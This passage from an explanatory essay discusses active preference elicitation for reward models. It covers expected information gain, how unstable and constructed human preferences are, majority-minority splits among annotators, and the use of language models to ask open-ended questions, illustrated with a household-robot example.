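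Bradley–Terry treats a person's weights as fixed. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% to 83% of pairs, compared with 73% to 78% for models of different people and 89% for models of an artificial person who followed fixed rules. By this measure, a person differs from one day to the next by more than half as much as people differ from one another. Some of the gap between real people and the artificial person is ordinary answer noise, because the artificial person made no mistakes.

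A larger study by the same group, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. A person's answers agreed slightly less between sessions that were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). Personal reward models made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for stable people. In three of four tests, the models' errors for the unstable group also increased with time since training.

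Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. A developer should prefer their early answers if they were getting tired, but their later answers if they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone aren't enough to determine which happened.

Repeating a question helps only a little with this. If someone answers the same question six times and gives A, A, A, B, B, B, the switch could reflect a change of mind, but random answers that came out three each way would also show a single clean switch one time in ten. Good evidence of real change requires several repeated questions whose answers switch at about the same time, and repeats leave room for fewer new questions. In both kidney studies, they took up 12 of the 60 comparisons in a session.

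### Preferences formed while answering

People may have no preference on some questions until somebody asks. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic borrows a joke about three baseball umpires to explain the possibilities. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The usual theory of preference learning matches the first umpire's view, since it assumes that a reward function exists and that people report it with some noise. Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third umpire's view.

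The best-known evidence comes from gamblers at a Las Vegas casino, whom Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic asked about pairs of bets like this one:

- An 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and otherwise a loss of 24.
- A 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and otherwise a loss of 5.

Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. Lichtenstein and Slovic also asked each gambler for the lowest price they would accept for each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. People give a lot of weight to the chance of winning when they choose, but when they name a price they seem to start from the size of the prize and adjust downwards too little.

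The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments meant to discredit this result, but the reversals persisted even with controls for 13 possible flaws. Later researchers eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but preference surveys seldom have any of these.

EIG has trouble with such people because it treats choices and prices as evidence about the same reward function. A system that asked only for choices would conclude that the gambler likes safe bets, a system that asked only for prices would conclude the opposite, and both would end up with narrow posteriors. Slovic does not say that choices show the true preference and prices distort it. In *The Construction of Preference*, a later book with the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe people as building preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available.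 Those cues include the system's own questions when it learns by asking.

These effects can be brief. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, then returned to where they started within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. If a robot's owner answers thirty related comparisons in one sitting, the answers may be consistent mainly because the owner settled on a temporary rule, yet the posterior would be just as narrow as if the rule were permanent.

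### Active selection after a change of mind

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* also simulated people whose weights changed after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some dropped every feature except the most important one, some went from using one feature to using many, and some switched to entirely new weights.

Before the change, both active methods beat random pairs. Afterwards, the results depended on the number of features. With five features and an early switch to a single feature, BALD was ahead of random pairs again within ten questions. Even after a complete change of weights, it took no more than twenty on average. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random pairs for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. The person had only 20 or 30 questions left after the change, and few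 real surveys would go on even that long.

The household robot example shows why recovery is slow. The 0.9/0.1 pair scores 0.531 bits at the start, but only 0.025 bits once the robot is 99% sure that its owner is brisk. If the owner then becomes roomy, this pair is the best question for detecting the change, but its low score gives the robot almost no reason to ask it. A robot that picks pairs at random still asks it occasionally.

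One fix is for the robot to rely less on old answers. If it allows a 5% chance that the owner has switched type since the last question, its confidence drops from 99% to 94% and the score of the revealing question rises to 0.13 bits. The simulation paper suggests similar remedies, such as ignoring the first few answers or giving recent ones more weight. These remedies help if the person is still working out a view, but they do harm if the person is getting tired, because they discount the early answers, which are then the better ones. Keswani and colleagues' data suggest that a developer often won't know which kind of person is answering.

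### Sixty to forty

Unless the designer arranges otherwise, a single reward function represents everyone who answers. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a blunt reply to a gentle one, 40% prefer the reverse, and everyone is sure of their own view. A single reward model fits this by giving the blunt reply a slightly higher reward, so that its predicted chance of being chosen is 60%. After 100 answers, the EIG of asking again is about 0.007 bits. The model treats nearly all of the remaining uncertainty about the next answer as noise, and the system moves on to questions on which people agree more.

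The opposite happened when a person who preferred brisk and a person who preferred roomy shared one robot. The robot's model allowed only those two preferences, so conflicting answers kept the odds even and the robot kept asking. With a reward model that can represent a near-tie, the learner settles on a near-tie and stops asking.

Now suppose the system gives each annotator a separate reward function and knows that 60% of people like blunt replies. A new annotator's answers match their own view 95% of the time. The blunt-or-gentle question has an EIG of 0.69 bits about that person, which makes it one of the best questions to ask. The score of 0.007 was for information about an average, while this one is for information about an individual. Which score should count depends on the purpose of the system, which EIG doesn't determine. Liu and colleagues regard the choice of target as the central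 difficulty. The target could be an average, the view of a subgroup, a separate reward function for each person or some robust compromise, and nobody has settled when sparse and conflicting comparisons are enough to estimate each of these. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), technical reports on chatbot training often leave the reasons for such choices partly or wholly unstated.

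A simpler way to model differences between annotators is to keep one reward function and give each annotator a separate noise scale β. The system can then choose the pair of question and annotator with the highest EIG. Once the posterior is narrow, the EIG of a near-tie grows with the square of β, so someone with β = 2 provides about 16 times as much information as someone with β = 0.5. This is sensible when annotators differ only in how careful they are. But if a thoughtful annotator sincerely sides with the majority on half of the questions and against it on the other half, their best-fitting β is about zero, the same as for someone who presses buttons at random. The EIG of asking them anything is then about zero too, so the method would gradually stop consulting people who disagree with the majority. Liu and colleagues describe versions in which β depends on the type of prompt, which helps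 with an annotator who knows medicine but not law, but not with one who has different preferences.

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that a single correct label makes no sense for subjective tasks, and that the system should choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. It describes Wang and Plank's 2023 method, which picks the most informative item and the most suitable annotator together, and a later method that tries to keep the chosen annotators representative of the range of opinion.

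The most thorough recent test is by Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Whom to Query for What*. Their system tries to predict how everyone in a group would answer a set of target questions while asking only a few people. In each round it does the following:

1. For each candidate question, a language model estimates how much each person's answer would reduce the uncertainty about that same person's answers to the target questions. The system adds these reductions up and picks the question with the highest total.
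2. It groups people whose answers and backgrounds are alike, and puts the question to the person at the centre of each group.
3. A network that links people through their backgrounds and answers fills in the likely answers of everyone else.

A 60–40 split doesn't lower the score in the first step, because the score is summed over individuals and each individual's view is still unknown. On an American election survey, with a tenth of the people answering in each round, predictions were 17.1% more accurate than those of the best competing method after one round and 12.6% after four. When Ding and colleagues replaced only the chosen questions with random ones, accuracy fell, and the gap grew with each round. Without the third step, accuracy improved only modestly.

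Filling in answers works worst for people who are unlike their neighbours. In one set of runs, accuracy for the 5% of people who were hardest to predict rose from 32% when the system asked a tenth of the group to 56% when it asked half. Accuracy for the whole group rose only from 49% to 51%. A developer looking only at the overall figure would see little reason to pay for more respondents, although the minority would benefit much more. The questions also came from a fixed list with fixed answers, so nobody could state a view that the list left out.

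*VISTA* (2026) instead keeps a separate posterior over each user's values. It draws 64 samples from that posterior and uses EPIG, a prediction-oriented score, to pick the survey question that should reveal most about the user's answers to a set of target questions. It can stop earlier for some users than for others, depending on how much their answers reveal. Somebody still has to choose the target questions, and a value that doesn't affect the answers to any of them won't affect which questions the system asks.

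### Asking in words

Open-ended questions can bring up things that a comparison misses because neither option shows them, and language models have made such questions practical. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), a model wrote free-form questions and invented concrete cases for people to judge, including some they might not have thought of themselves. The model decided what to ask from the conversation so far, without computing a score.

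In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) combined this with EIG in a system called OPEN, which they tested on recommending news articles. GPT-4 listed ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by importance. OPEN used the ranking to set the prior, with more uncertainty about the weights of higher-ranked features. It then described each option by two of the ten features, which allows 990 pairs of options, and chose the pair with the highest EIG. GPT-4 turned that pair into an ordinary question with two example articles.

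About 40 people used each version for five minutes and then chose between real articles in 15 pairs. OPEN's comparisons improved its predictions faster than comparisons that GPT-4 wrote without any calculation. Given the same answers, the Bayesian model also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. GPT-4's free-form questions did much better than its comparisons, which suggests that a fixed list of features leaves out a good deal. If GPT-4 leaves local news off the list, OPEN can't ask about it. A longer list would make such gaps rarer, but it would also give the system more weights to learn. In the simulations of people changing their minds, going from five features to ten eliminated the advantage of active selection.

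A developer could also score free-form questions by EIG, using a language model to simulate the replies and computing how far each would narrow the posterior. Suppose the household robot considers asking "What bothers you about how I move around?" and the language model simulates four equally likely replies, each pointing to a different feature. The question could then score up to two bits, twice the maximum for a comparison. "You keep driving over the rug" isn't among the simulated replies, so it adds nothing to the score, but the owner can still say it, which is an advantage over asking about A and B. EIG therefore undervalues open questions, because it leaves out the unanticipated replies that make them most useful.

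De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, object to counting bits at all in this setting. A recruiter can ask whether a candidate would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Either answer may carry one bit, but only the first is very useful. The value of information would distinguish the two questions if the recruiter had a definite decision in mind, but in an open interview there may not be one yet. A checklist of topics would also fall short, because it would miss a candidate's unexpected mention of having worked at NASA.

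The obvious alternative is to let a language model judge what is worth pursuing, and De Lima and Yang tested how far models agree on this. They asked 11 open models whether each of 142 short arguments was worth pursuing for each of 71 debate topics. All the models could recognise an argument that belonged to its topic, but their scores otherwise differed widely, with most correlations between pairs of models falling between 0.2 and 0.6. For example, one argument was that a multi-party system makes it harder to pass policies. For the topic of opposing collectivism, three models scored it 0.97 or higher, while three Qwen models scored it almost zero. Interviewers built on different models would therefore follow different leads. The study can't show which interviewer would learn more of what matters, because nobody has a record of what was worth finding out.

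The methods work best in sequence. The household robot could ask its ten matched pairs twice, notice that the owner's two sets of answers agree far more often than an indifferent person's would, and then ask why. If the owner mentions the rug, the designer can add it as a feature. The sofa question then scores 0.30 bits, and ordinary comparisons can measure how much the rug matters. Those comparisons are still needed because a reason that someone gives in words may carry a different weight when they choose, as Slovic's gamblers suggest, and because the owner may have thought of the rug only when the robot asked.
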